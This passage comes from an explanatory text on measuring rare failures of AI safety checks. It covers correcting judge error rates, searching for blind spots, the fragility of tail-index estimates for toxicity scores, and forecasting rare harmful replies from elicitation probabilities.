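The correction is also unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose the judge flags 0.5% of all replies. In a sample of 500, it flags three (0.6%), but people find no failures. The corrected estimate is then 0.5 + (0 − 0.6) = −0.1%, which is impossible for a failure rate. Because the sample contains no real failures, it can reveal the judge's false alarms but not the failures it misses. Even an accurate rate doesn't identify which replies are dangerous, so it can't replace a screen or an alarm.

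### Looking for disagreements

Random and banded samples show how often a cheap measure fails. To learn how it fails, researchers can look for likely errors by examining items where two cheap measures disagree, following up on user reports, or having testers write dangerous items designed to score as safe. In Chen and colleagues' study of compression, for example, keyword matching and a trained classifier disagreed about 56 replies, and having a person read those 56 was enough to show that keyword matching was at fault.

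One confirmed case proves that a blind spot exists, but the number of cases found doesn't show how common they are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that optimising for a bad behaviour can turn up instances too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching the wrong kinds of input. Researchers should therefore keep cases found by such a search separate from the random sample when they estimate a rate.

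*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a cheap measure helps such a search in robotics. It uses simulators and other cheap tests to choose which scenarios to test on a more expensive system. The method combines the cheap scores with a model fitted to the expensive results so far. It weights the cheap scores much as β does above, but separately for each group of similar scenarios. It also spreads the tests over different kinds of scenario so that they don't keep finding the same failure.

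The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. On a four-legged robot, about a fifth of the tests it chose revealed severe failures and a competing method found none, but this comparison used only two runs.

How much the cheap tests contributed depended on the task. In one driving task, the expensive test simulated a car that followed a planning program's decisions, and the cheap test replayed the scenario without letting those decisions move the car. In the regions where failures occurred, the average correlation between the cheap scores and the fitted model's predictions was only about 0.15. The method therefore gave the cheap scores almost no weight, so most of its advantage on that task must have come from other parts, such as spreading out the tests.

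In a second driving task, which paired real video with a synthetic copy, the correlation was about 0.5. With the cheap scores, 24% of the chosen tests found a failure, compared with 14% to 17% without them. The correlation may be weaker in failure regions partly because of range restriction, since failures resemble one another more than scenarios in general do. But the search takes place in those regions, so a high correlation over all scenarios wouldn't have made the cheap test more useful.

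### Fitting a curve to the worst scores

Because extreme items are so scarce, it is tempting to fit a curve to the highest scores in a modest sample and extend it. Estimates of tail dependence and Kwa and colleagues' tests of reward models both raise questions about what happens beyond the observed data. A common method takes the scores above a high threshold and fits

P(score exceeds the threshold by more than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

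where σ sets the scale and ξ, the *tail index*, sets the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, a ξ of zero means an exponential decline, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that testing too few prompts can produce a misleading difference in tail shape. Zhou gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, with and without random noise added to the model's input, and scored the replies with a toxicity classifier. With 2,000 prompts, the tail-shape parameter ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, an apparent difference of 0.28. Both fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

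The first result came from having too few extreme scores. Zhou fitted the curve to the top 5%, so 2,000 prompts supplied only 100 scores for each estimate. The standard error of the difference between two estimates is about

(1 + ξ)√(2/n),

where n is the number of scores above the threshold. With n = 100 and ξ near 0.8, this is 0.25, so a difference of 0.28 or more would arise by chance over a quarter of the time.

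Even the estimates from 30,000 prompts were misleading. The classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, and very toxic replies bunch just below 1, which distorts the fit. When Zhou put the scores on a scale without an upper limit, the tail index for four models fell from between 0.9 and 1.2 to between −0.18 and 0, so the apparent heavy tails disappeared. Many safety measures have a similar ceiling, including judges that score from 1 to 10 and probes that output a probability.

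The choice of threshold caused a third false result. Zhou compared the models at five thresholds, and at one of them two models seemed to have clearly different tails. The difference didn't hold at nearby thresholds, so a researcher who reported only that one could have published a false finding.

Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts, even when the tails are light. That is close to the 30,000 checks needed to limit the missed cases to ten in the earlier example. If the scores have to come from the expensive measure, fitting a curve therefore takes no fewer checks than counting missed cases directly. Zhou studied only one set of prompts, and only one pair of models was similar enough on average for a fair comparison, so tail shape may still be informative for other prompts or models.

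### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Forecasting is more promising when researchers can measure the probability of a failure, not just whether one occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses *elicitation probabilities*, the chances that particular queries will produce a given behaviour, to predict how risk grows as a model receives more queries. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so researchers with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance of a specific harmful reply even if it is one in a billion.

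To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose that among 1,000 test queries the 100th-highest elicitation probability is one in a billion, the tenth-highest is one in ten million, and the highest is one in 100,000. Each tenfold step towards the top multiplies the probability by 100. If this pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 queries will have a probability of about one in ten. The test itself would almost certainly have produced no harmful replies, but the extrapolation points to a serious problem after release.

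The forecast depends on the pattern continuing. If the probability rose only 30-fold at each further step, the worst of 100,000 queries would have a probability of about one in 110. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests adding estimates of uncertainty and testing how well each extreme-value distribution fits. The forecast also assumes that the test queries resemble future ones, so the paper suggests drawing them from past use or a small trial release. Attackers who invent a new kind of query would break that assumption.

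The accuracy of related forecasts gives some idea of what to expect. Feng and colleagues' forecasts of repeated jailbreak attempts were off by less than two percentage points on average, but they covered a known attack on the same requests. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which predicted behaviour in a live system, was off by a factor of 21 for one failure.

Developers can test such a forecast while the stakes are still low. After 10,000 real queries, they can compare the highest elicitation probability among them with the forecast value, and refit the curve before expanding the release to 100,000 queries.
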